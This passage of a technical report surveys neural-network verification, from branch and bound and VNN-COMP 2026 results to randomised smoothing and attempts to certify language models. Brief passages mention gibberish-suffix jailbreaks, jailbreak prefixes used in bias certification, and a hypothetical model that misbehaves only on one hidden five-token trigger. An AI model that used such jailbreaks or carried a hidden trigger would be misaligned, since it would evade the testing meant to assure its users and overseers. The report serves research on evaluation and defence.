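For a range of −2 to 2, the upper line is *y*/2 + 1. Suppose the example network's output is *f* = ReLU(*y*₁) + ReLU(*y*₂), and the specification requires *f* to be at most 2.5. The true maximum is 2, so the requirement holds. Intervals give an upper limit of 4. The lines give (*y*₁/2 + 1) + (*y*₂/2 + 1), which simplifies to *x*₁ + 2 and is at most 3. This limit is closer to the true maximum but still too high to prove the requirement.

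Branch and bound closes the remaining gap. The verifier picks a ReLU unit whose input may have either sign, splits the problem into a negative case and a non-negative case, and computes new bounds for each. If a case is still inconclusive, the verifier splits it again.

| Case | Upper bound on *f* | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| *y*₁ negative | (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| *y*₁ not negative, *y*₂ negative | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 2 |
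| neither negative | 2*x*₁ | 2 |

Every case stays below 2.5, so the requirement holds for all inputs. The first case needed no second split because its bound was already low enough.

For ReLU networks this procedure is complete, but each split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units to split could require 2^300 cases, a practical consequence of the problem's NP-completeness. Tools reduce the number of cases by tightening the bounds before they split, adjusting the slope λ separately for each unit. They also compute bounds for thousands of cases at once on a GPU.

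The VNN-COMP 2026 competition results give an idea of how much this helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that Ladner and colleagues describe, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds, without splitting. It proved 544 properties in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, adds branch and bound and several other refinements, and it proved 1,982.

### What the 2026 tools could settle

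Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost and stop it when it reaches the limit. α,β-CROWN, built by a team led from the University of Illinois, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. Four of the benchmarks cover most of the range in network size.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Instances α,β-CROWN settled |
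|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | ten requirements on the advice | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | same class if each colour value changes by at most 1 level in 255 | 123 of 200 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | same class after small changes | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | same class after changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |

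An instance counts as settled if the tool proves the property or finds a counterexample. Counterexamples account for 47 of the ACAS Xu results and 33 of the CIFAR-100 results.

ACAS Xu is the aviation task on which Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested their tree ensembles. When researchers first verified its neural networks in 2017, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds per check, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them. Most checks on the tree ensembles took about a second, but one requirement took ten minutes. The hardware was different, so the times aren't directly comparable. Still, on this task, which has five inputs, trees no longer have much of an advantage in verification time.

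The vision transformers are much smaller than the ResNets but harder to verify, because a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, contains more kinds of non-linear operation than a ReLU network, and a verifier has to bound each of them. The benchmark uses transformers cut down to two or three layers, with one standard component replaced by a simpler one. These networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

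Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, including many that no other tool could settle, at about a second each. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that wrongly approved everything would also get a perfect score. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Until someone checks its proofs independently, 123 is the safer figure.

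Selection also skews the CIFAR-100 figure, but downward. The designers left out images that basic linear bounds could already verify, so α,β-CROWN would have settled more than 80% of an ordinary sample.

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances for VGG-16, a well-known network from 2014. Fifteen took under half a minute each, and the other three took between 17 and 19 minutes, presumably because more of the pixels could change. This shows that a verifier can handle a network of this size, but each proof covers only images very close to one photograph.

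### Why parameter count misleads

Some networks with tens of millions of parameters are easy to verify. One benchmark in the competition contains specially structured networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero. The property covers every pair of inputs between −2 and 2. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth overall, settled all 32 instances in at most 16 seconds each.

Small networks can be hard to verify. Another benchmark tests the stability of a drone controller whose network has 275 parameters, according to Ladner and colleagues. PyRAT, which finished third, settled only 8 of the 80 instances, although the top two tools settled all of them. On a set of traffic-sign classifiers with about one to two million parameters, no tool proved any property. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances and left the other nine unresolved.

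Whether a network can be verified depends mainly on how many of its ReLU units have inputs whose sign the verifier can't determine in advance. If the network's inputs vary only slightly, the input to most units stays on one side of zero. Each of these units is then linear, and the network reduces to something close to one linear formula, however many parameters it has. This happens in VGG-16 when a single pixel of a photograph changes. As the input set grows, more units can take either sign and the verifier's bounds become looser, which makes units in later layers appear able to take either sign too.

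The Relusplitter benchmark isolates this effect. Its designers rewrite a network so that more of its units can take either sign but it still computes exactly the same function. This doesn't change whether the property holds, but it makes the property harder to prove. The top two tools still settled all 120 instances, which include some of the original networks, but PyRAT settled only 94.

The traffic-sign classifiers are difficult for a different reason. They round weights and intermediate signals to +1 or −1, so a unit's output jumps instead of rising steadily, and straight lines fit a jump poorly. Some instances also allow every pixel value to change by up to 15 levels.

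The size of a verified network therefore means little unless the input set is also specified. A proof for 67 million parameters and two inputs can take much less computation than one for 70,000 parameters and 3,072 inputs. Verification is harder for carmakers because a camera supplies many inputs and the useful input sets are wide.

### What a provable network gives up

Ordinary image classifiers usually fail even local robustness, because for most images some tiny change flips the answer. A better verifier would only find more of these counterexamples, so researchers have to train the network differently to get proofs of robustness.

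In certified training, the training program computes bounds on what the network could output for any permitted change to each training image. It then adjusts the weights so that the correct class scores highest even at the worst end of those bounds. The resulting network is more robust and easier to bound. But this training also penalises the network for loose bounds, even when no permitted change would cause a mistake, and this rules out many accurate functions.

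For one of the competition's benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy counts only the images for which the verifier also proved that no permitted change alters the answer.

| Images and largest change per colour value | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
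|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ladner and colleagues describe these as state-of-the-art results for certified training, but they are far below the accuracy of ordinary classifiers. Simple models trained on the features of DINOv2, the pretrained vision network described earlier, reach 98.0% on CIFAR-10. Networks trained to be provably robust to changes of 2/255 are about 13 to 14 percentage points less accurate, and at 8/255 the gap is about 41 points. Part of this gap comes from DINOv2's pretraining, but ResNet reached 93.57% without pretraining. At 8/255, the normal network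 is only seven points more accurate than the random forest from the previous section.

So the premise of equal performance still fails if the carmaker verifies a neural network directly. It would have to replace its best network with a less accurate one, much as it would if it switched to trees, and it would get proofs for about a third of the images at the larger distance.

The wide network at 2/255 also shows how computing time limits verification. It is more accurate than the normal one on unaltered images, but the verifier proved fewer of its answers robust and ran out of time on more than twice as many. The share of images on which the network is both correct and robust is between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide network and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the normal one. Because these ranges overlap, it is unknown which network is more robust. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000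 checks ran out of time. At 1,000 seconds each, they used about five weeks of computing without producing an answer.

### Replacing the proof with a vote

TinyImageNet's images are scaled down to 64 by 64 pixels. For full-size photographs, the most successful method is randomised smoothing, which needs only to run the network, without examining its internals.

The method adds random noise to every colour value of the photograph and records the network's answer. It repeats this many times, and the class with the most votes becomes the answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning class gets a share *p* of the votes, where *p* is more than half, no change to the photograph smaller than

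*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the outcome. Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that marks off a fraction *p* of a normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all colour values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1.

The theorem holds because a small change to the photograph only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the winning class's share of the votes can't fall fast. In the worst case, the boundary between the two classes is a flat surface at right angles to the shift, and the winning share drops to exactly half at distance *R*. With σ = 0.25, a 90% share guarantees the answer up to a distance of 0.32, and a 99% share up to 0.58.

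The guarantee is probabilistic because *p* has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to calculate a lower limit for *p* that would be too high at most once in a thousand times. Even if every copy gives the same answer, they can conclude only that *p* exceeds about 0.99993, which limits *R* to about 0.95 when σ = 0.25. The theorem also applies to the vote over all possible noise, but in use the system has to sample that vote. This requires many runs of the network for each photograph and leaves a small chance that the system returns a different answer.

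On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% for changes up to a distance of 0.5. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by combining two existing networks without further training. An image-generating model removes the added noise, and a classifier then labels the cleaned image. Together they have roughly 860 million parameters, about six times as many as VGG-16. The classifier alone gets about 89% of unaltered photographs right, so the loss of accuracy is much smaller than in certified training on CIFAR-10.

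The distance of 0.5 is small, though. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a typical ImageNet input, it changes each value by about a third of one level on a scale of 0 to 255. Randomised smoothing makes the size of the network almost irrelevant, but it gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof, and that guarantee covers only images within a small distance of each photograph.

### Whether to believe the verifier

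Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on that input, but when the verifier reports a proof, the user has to trust the software.

Trust in a verifier's results is not always justified. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked NeuralSAT second among that year's tools. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples against it. Of these, 86 came from a sentence-classification benchmark and eight from SoundnessBench, whose designers hide counterexamples where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN made one error, also on SoundnessBench.

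These totals combine false proofs, which could put an unsafe network into a car, with claims of a violation that lack a valid counterexample, which mostly waste an engineer's time. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 errors on the same list, and its developer reports that a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. The published totals do not show how many of NeuralSAT's 94 errors are of each kind.

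The scoring is also more lenient than a safety regulator would be. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so a tool that is wrong once in twenty answers still ends up with a positive score. A negative total on a benchmark counts as zero, so NeuralSAT could finish fourth despite its errors. The organisers eventually want to require tools to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

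Even a correct verifier usually proves something about an idealised network. The mathematics assumes exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function some networks use in place of ReLU:

SoftSign(*x*) = *x*/(1 + |*x*|).

In exact arithmetic, the function never decreases as *x* rises. But in standard 32-bit arithmetic, raising *x* from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994. A proof that the function never decreases would therefore be correct for exact arithmetic but wouldn't hold for the program. Rounding also makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware.

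The obvious remedy is to verify the program itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest containing 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right answer in 11% of cases, a wrong answer in 3%, and no verdict in the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

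Some specialised tools do account for rounding, but there is still a trade-off between speed and full soundness. PyRAT's developers say its results are sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. They chose a machine without a GPU for the 2025 competition, but in 2026 they chose one with a GPU, for which they do not make this claim.

Rounding has made it hard to decide which tool is right when two disagree. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small margin, so the rules could count both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's refutation as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the constraints exactly. If its output breaks the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

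### A verifier written by AI

The tool that came second in 2026, vibecheck, is largely the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used the agent to build it in two months. Bak is one of the competition's organisers. Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points against 2,344.0 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of research by several universities. It settled 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, with no incorrect results, and came first on SoundnessBench.

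Most of vibecheck's techniques were already known, although its developers think that its method for branch and bound on a GPU may be new. The result bears on whether verification is practical, because building the tool is part of the work of producing a proof, and two people with an AI agent can now build a competitive tool in a couple of months. Wehbe and Bak also entered nnenum, Bak's older tool, which finished eleventh with 58 errors. Vibecheck made no errors on a few thousand instances, which is good evidence that it is reliable, but independently checkable proofs are more desirable when no person wrote the code line by line.

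### Memory, and the distance to frontier models

A verifier also has to fit the proof and the network's weights into memory, and in a wide network the weights can be large. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units takes up about 4 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin borrowed a technique from the training of large models, in which each of two GPUs stores half the weights and fetches the rest when needed. With linear bounds alone, this cut peak memory use by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds.

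With branch and bound it saved nothing, because the weights took up little of the memory. The verifier has to store the adjustable slope λ for every unit, with a separate set for each property and each case it is working on. For a digit classifier with about 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes filled about 1.5 gigabytes. For the larger CIFAR-100 ResNet, the figures were about 95 megabytes and more than 4 gigabytes. Processing fewer cases at once uses less memory but takes longer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin say the next step is to divide the slopes among GPUs.

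Frontier models are far larger than anything in these experiments. The leading American laboratories do not publish the size of their models, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a language model whose weights anyone can download, had a trillion parameters in 2025. That is about 1,200 times as many as the pair of networks that Carlini and colleagues used for randomised smoothing, and about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. It is 260,000 times as many as the larger CIFAR-100 ResNet and 13 million times as many as the largest vision transformer in the competition. The last ratio is the most relevant because frontier language models are also transformers. Even for those tiny transformers, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 properties unsettled.

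## What can be proved about a language model?

A language model receives a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the sequence. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Such a model is hard to verify because it is large, the number of possible prompts is enormous, and most of what people require of it concerns meaning.

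### How many prompts there are

A vocabulary of *V* tokens allows *V*^*n* prompts of exactly *n* tokens, and only slightly more if shorter prompts are included. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that verification researchers still use as a test case, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts prompts of up to 1,024 tokens. "Are you a robot?" is five tokens long, and there are about 3 × 10^23 prompts of that length. A machine that tried a million prompts per second would need ten billion years to try them all. The number of prompts is about 10^94 for 20 tokens and about 10^4,814 for GPT-2's full 1,024. With a vocabulary of 200,000 and a limit of a million tokens, realistic figures for a frontier model, the number has 5.3 million digits.

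A black-box verifier can run the model but can't look inside it. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier of this kind must, in the worst case, try every prompt in the set. If it skips one, another model could give a forbidden answer to that prompt and the same answers to all the others, and the verifier couldn't tell the two models apart.

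Most of these prompts are gibberish, but a proof that covered only well-formed English would miss a known kind of attack. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues showed that adding strings of apparent gibberish, found by automatic search, to a request could make chatbots answer questions they would otherwise refuse.

A verifier that reads the weights can treat many inputs at once, so the counting argument doesn't apply to it. A proof is therefore possible in principle, though still very hard to find. In *For GPT-style LLMs, is it possible to prove statements like the following?*, a user of the forum LessWrong asks whether anyone could prove that no prefix makes a model behave in a particular way. One reply is that such proofs are possible in theory but "not remotely practical".

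Trying every prompt works if the application allows only a few. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making Of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool for language models that choose actions in a task with known states, such as a game on a small board. The tool describes a state in a prompt, reads the model's chosen action from its answer, and repeats this for each state the action can lead to. A separate program then checks whether the resulting system meets a safety requirement, such as keeping the chance of reaching a forbidden state below some limit. The model's size hardly matters because the method doesn't require analysing its weights. But the result holds only for those exact prompts, and only if the model always answers the same prompt in the same way.

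### What "harmless" would have to mean

Suppose someone had unlimited computing power and wanted to prove this:

*For all prompts p: the model's answer to p is harmless.*

Prompts and answers are strings of tokens, which a verifier can handle, but "harmless" has no definition in terms of strings. A list of banned phrases would miss a dangerous instruction that is worded differently and would block a history essay that quotes a banned phrase. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, give the example of a user who asks whether it is safe to take some painkillers with a glass of wine. Whether "yes" is harmless depends on the drug, the dose and the person, and the prompt may mention none of them.

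A second model could judge the outputs. The specification would then be precise, but the theorem would be about agreement with that judge, much as the proof about the taxiing aircraft was about generated images instead of real ones.

Some requirements on the output are easy to state, for example that an answer must never contain a certain password. A few lines of code can enforce that by checking each answer before it is sent, so a proof about the network would add little. Most requirements that would justify the effort of verifying a language model are ones nobody can write down.

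Even a requirement that looks precise can be hard to formalize. Under recent EU legislation, a chatbot must disclose that it is not human when a user asks. The reply is easy to specify, but it is hard to specify which inputs count as asking, because users can phrase the question in nearly endless ways. Casadio and colleagues list "Am I speaking with a person?" and "Aren't you a chatbot?" among them.

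### Bounds through attention

Verification researchers have mostly fallen back on local robustness, now around a chosen prompt instead of an image. Bound propagation is again the natural method.

Attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens, makes this harder than it is in a ReLU network. For each token, an attention layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of every token so far, turns the results into positive weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. Attention therefore multiplies together quantities that all depend on the input, whereas a ReLU network multiplies only by fixed weights.

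Suppose a query and a key are single numbers that both equal *x*, which lies between −1 and 1. Their product, *x*², lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats the factors as independent and gives −1 to 1. The layer then takes the exponential, which truly ranges from 1 to 2.72, but interval arithmetic gives 0.37 to 2.72 and uses that wider range to bound the next layer.

Shi and colleagues built the first verifier for transformers in 2020 and used linear bounds to verify sentiment classifiers of up to three layers. Another approach represents the possible values as a zonotope, which *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) defines as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by an unknown between −1 and 1. Because different quantities share the same unknowns, terms can cancel, as they do with linear bounds. A product of two unknowns doesn't fit this form, so the verifier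 has to enclose it using a new unknown, which makes the result looser.

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, adapted zonotopes to attention. Their tool, DeepT, could prove that a classifier's answer stays the same when any of the words in a sentence are replaced by synonyms, a change that people recognise. If each of 20 words has five options, there are about 10^14 versions of the sentence, and a verifier with access to the weights can enclose them all in one zonotope instead of testing each one.

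The bounds have since improved. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses adjustable bounds and verifies many instances that earlier methods could not, with a bigger advantage in deeper networks. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) refines the verifier's approximations to make results more precise.

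The largest language model with published certificates of this kind appears to be the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method for proving that the top-scoring next token stays the same when the vectors that represent the prompt change slightly. The method encloses the network's derivatives near the prompt in a zonotope and uses them to bound the scores of candidate tokens. For changes within a radius of 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 prompts.

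These certificates are not quite proofs, because they depend on a safety multiplier that may be too small. With a multiplier of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the prompts, but checks found unsound results. At 2.0, the checks found none in 450 trials on GPT-2 and a smaller model. That is good evidence that 2.0 is usually enough, but a sound verifier needs an argument that it always is.

A radius of 0.002 is also so small that the region very likely contains no other token. If so, the certificate covers only one real prompt, along with nearby vectors that no typed text would produce. It also covers only a single step, so to certify a whole answer, the verifier has to succeed for every token in it. If it succeeded 40% of the time, independently for each token, it could certify only about 1% of five-token continuations.

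Researchers are trying to verify larger models. In September 2026 Duong, Le and Nguyen, two of whom develop the verifier NeuralSAT, released *ZonoGPT*, subtitled *Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models*. An abstract domain is a way of representing sets of values, for example as intervals or zonotopes, so the work addresses the part of bound propagation that attention makes most difficult. It seems to be a step towards verifying large GPT models rather than a finished method. In the same month Ladner and Althoff (2026) wrote in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model, and they worked on GPT-2 one layer at a time.

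Better bounds cannot prove a property that is false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word in a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time. Some of these changes may be mistakes, but others are probably reasonable, since the right continuation can depend on which synonym is used. Requiring the same answer for every synonym is sensible for a sentiment classifier but often wrong for a model that writes text.

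Developers could try to make a language model easier to verify, as they can with image classifiers, by training it with a limit on how fast its output can change anywhere as the input changes. Agarwal and colleagues argue that such limits become more pessimistic as they compound across layers, and that they keep attention from concentrating sharply on one token, which many tasks require. The model would lose ability and gain only very small certified regions. The premise that verifiable models perform equally well would therefore fail here, as it did for provably robust image classifiers.

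### Verifying a classifier of sentences

A more modest plan is to verify a small network beside the language model instead of the language model itself. The safeNLP benchmark in the 2026 verification competition does this for two tasks: recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and recognising medical questions. Ladner and colleagues report that a language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, its embedding, which a small network then classifies. The small network has 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units and about 4,000 parameters.

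To build a specification, the designers took a sentence from the class of interest and generated variations with the same meaning. Some had typos, some had altered words, and a chatbot rephrased others completely. They computed the embedding of each variation and found the smallest box containing them all. The specification requires the network to classify every point in the box correctly.

The best tools do this easily because there are so few inputs. α,β-CROWN left 209 main-track instances unsettled, and at least 126 of those were about images. At most 83 could have come from safeNLP, so it must have settled at least 997 of safeNLP's 1,080 instances, each within 20 seconds. The network is smaller than the ones for aircraft collision avoidance, and the verifier is again working with something like tabular data.

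But the columns of this table have no names, and the proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, which does most of the computation. Trees trained on the features of an image network had the same weakness. Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between regions of embeddings and sets of sentences the embedding gap, and it causes three problems.

Most points in a box don't correspond to any sentence. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, while the sentences that define it may number a few dozen. If the network misclassifies a corner that corresponds to no sentence, the proof fails even though no user could trigger the error.

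The box may contain sentences that differ in meaning from the original. Casadio and colleagues used the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which isn't a question about whether the listener is human. If its embedding lies in the box, a successful proof guarantees that the network misclassifies it.

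Other sentences that do ask the question may fall outside every box. The proof doesn't cover these sentences, which is the most serious problem for anyone who has to comply with a disclosure law. Larger boxes would include more of them, but would also be harder to verify and take in more unrelated sentences. Casadio and colleagues measured this trade-off by generating new variations and counting how many landed in the verified regions. Boxes built from variations of a sentence were easier to verify and contained more of the new variations than balls of a fixed radius around the sentence, partly because the boxes fit the sentences more closely. Training the network on the same boxes made it easier to verify without reducing coverage.

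This is an improvement, but the specification still depends on a sample of sentences and on how another network arranges them. The benchmark's designers suggest putting a verified classifier in front of a larger model as a filter, which could send a fixed, truthful reply when it recognises the question. The guarantee would then apply only to the filter, and only inside the boxes.

### Turning attention into an automaton

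Agarwal and colleagues try to replace the language model with a weighted automaton, which computer scientists already know how to analyse. The automaton has a fixed number of states. Each token multiplies the weights on those states by a matrix, and the final weights give a value for the whole string, such as its probability. Existing algorithms can compare two automata, shrink them and check their properties for strings of every length. If a model were equivalent to an automaton, a verifier could in principle cover all its prompts without listing them.

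The conversion goes through a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, had already used this connection to certify robustness. It works because attention computes a weighted average, and a weighted average can be updated as new terms arrive. Suppose the first two tokens have values 10 and 20 and weights 1 and 3. The average so far is 70/4 = 17.5. A third token with value 0 and weight 4 brings the total weight to 8, so the new average is 17.5 × 4/8 + 0 × 4/8 = 8.75, which is what attention gives when it looks at all three at once. The memory needs only the average and the total weight. (As printed, the construction divides by the total once more at the end. Dropping that step repairs it.)

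This part is exact, but it covers a single attention layer followed only by an output function. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with several attention heads and a network that processes each token separately.

Converting the recurrent network to an automaton is approximate because the network's memory, which holds real numbers, can take infinitely many values. Agarwal and colleagues build a large table whose rows are the possible beginnings of a string and whose columns are the possible endings. Each entry is the network's output for the combined string. If the table has low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate all its rows, a small automaton can reproduce it. Otherwise, the researchers keep only the strongest patterns.

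The table includes every beginning and ending up to a chosen length. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a maximum length of two tokens, it has 2.5 billion rows and as many columns, or about 6 × 10^18 entries. The method therefore has to list the prompts, which it was supposed to avoid. The method might be practical for a model with an alphabet of a few symbols, or if someone found a way to estimate the table from a small part of it.

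Agarwal and colleagues also propose a test that needs only samples of a model's output. If the test accepts, then with a chosen level of confidence the model's distribution over strings is close to the automaton's. If the absolute differences in probability sum to at most ε over all strings, and the automaton never produces a string on a forbidden list, then the model produces one with probability at most ε/2. This bound would be useful for a closed model, but it only limits how often the model produces forbidden strings and doesn't rule them out.

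### Certificates from samples

If it is enough to bound how often a model fails, we can use a much simpler method. We can draw prompts at random from a stated distribution, count the failures, and use a standard formula to bound the true failure rate. Chaudhary and colleagues applied this method to reading comprehension in QuaCer-C and to bias in LLMCert-B, both begun in 2024. QuaCer-C generates questions by following random paths through a graph of facts. LLMCert-B takes prompts that differ only in the group of people mentioned, puts a randomly drawn prefix in front of them, and uses an automatic detector to decide whether the answers differ in a biased way.

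This method needs only the model's answers, so it works on even the largest closed models. Chaudhary and colleagues used it to obtain informative bounds for several leading ones. Bound propagation through a transformer works only on far smaller models. The requirement also doesn't have to be a formula over tokens, because a person or a program can judge each answer, though any mistakes in judging then affect the certificate.

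Testing gives a weaker guarantee than proof. If *n* independent prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Prompts tested without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 100 million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 5.8 million |
| 300 | 1% | 1 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
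| 3 million | 0.0001% | 100 |

The third row might be adequate for a tool that summarises meeting notes, but even the last row might not be for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Judging the answers to 3 million prompts would also be a lot of work.

The numbers in the table don't apply when an attacker chooses the prompts, because the limit covers only prompts drawn from the stated distribution. Suppose a model behaves well unless its prompt is one particular sequence of five tokens. If the test draws five-token prompts uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary, each has a chance of about 3 × 10^−24 of being that sequence. The model will pass, and its failure rate on that distribution is negligible, but someone who knows the sequence can trigger the failure every time.

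LLMCert-B partly addresses this by including among its prefixes known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's training), as well as mixtures and perturbations of them. This gives a fair estimate of how well the model resists those kinds of attack. It can't bound the success of an attack that nobody has thought of, because no one can sample from a distribution of unknown attacks. Randomised smoothing also relies on sampling, but its theorem covers even the worst image within the certified distance, and the certificates for language models have no such theorem.

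### Proofs that use an explanation

The number of cases in a proof depends on how much the prover knows about the model. Someone who understands why a network gives the right answer can group millions of inputs and deal with each group in one step. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to gain that kind of understanding by working out which computations a network's weights carry out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned such explanations into proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

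Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower bound on a transformer's accuracy at finding the largest of a few numbers, over all possible sequences. In the main version, the input is four numbers from 0 to 63, and the model has one attention layer with a single attention head. The model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output.

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) sequences. It gives the exact accuracy, which is close to 100%, and requires no understanding of how the model works. For sequences of ten numbers instead of four, it would need about 10^18 runs.

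A shorter proof uses the explanation. The model makes a mistake only if smaller numbers together draw enough attention away from the largest one. The proof can therefore group sequences by features such as their largest number, their last number and the closest rival, and work out the worst case for each group. The number of groups grows roughly with the cube of the vocabulary size, so there are about 64^3, or 262,144, however long the sequences are. This approach lowers the guaranteed accuracy by a few percentage points. Even shorter proofs replace the model's weight matrices with simple approximations and bound the error. The shortest proof guaranteed correct answers for less than half of the sequences, although the model gets nearly all of them right.

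Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and among proofs of similar length, more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. A proof can therefore test an explanation of a network, because an explanation that can't be used to prove anything faster than brute force is probably missing something.

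Noise in the weights held them back. After the explanation has accounted for the main pattern in a weight matrix, small leftovers with no visible structure remain. In practice they mostly cancel, but a proof that doesn't check them one by one has to assume they all add up in the same direction. A hundred leftovers of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but the worst case is 100. The errors also build up from one step of the computation to the next, so the problem should get worse in deeper models.

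Later in 2024, Wu and colleagues extended the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their explanation produced a proof about three times as fast as brute force, and for 45% of the networks it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. Explanations published earlier by other researchers gave no useful bound, which shows how a proof can expose a gap in an explanation. But proofs about 20-token prompts would require a far larger saving than threefold, because there are far more than 14,400 possible prompts.

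For larger models, researchers often explain a substitute instead of the model itself. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a network trained to reproduce the activity in one layer of a language model using a small number of active features, which people can then label. Ladner and Althoff tested how far these labels can be trusted. They replaced one word with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst layer of GPT-2, only 27% of all the features in either set appeared in both.

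They then used a verifier to bound the largest difference between the stand-in and the model over a region of nearby inputs. The bounds grew in later layers. Attacks also found larger actual differences there, so the verifier's looseness was not the only cause. Retraining the stand-in with verification in mind cut the bound by about 90% in the layer they studied, but only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in place. Part of the trouble is that GPT-2's own predictions are fragile. The regions also came from sampled inputs at each layer, so the bounds don't amount to a proof about the whole model.

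A compact proof about a frontier model would require explaining nearly everything that affects the property being proved. Anthropic's interpretability team stated in December 2026 that complete accounts of a model's mechanisms had been difficult to produce. AI systems might eventually do much of the work of finding explanations and proofs, but they would still have to deal with the noise in the weights, and many properties of a large model may have no short proof.

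## Do concept bottleneck models supply the missing interpretable competitor?

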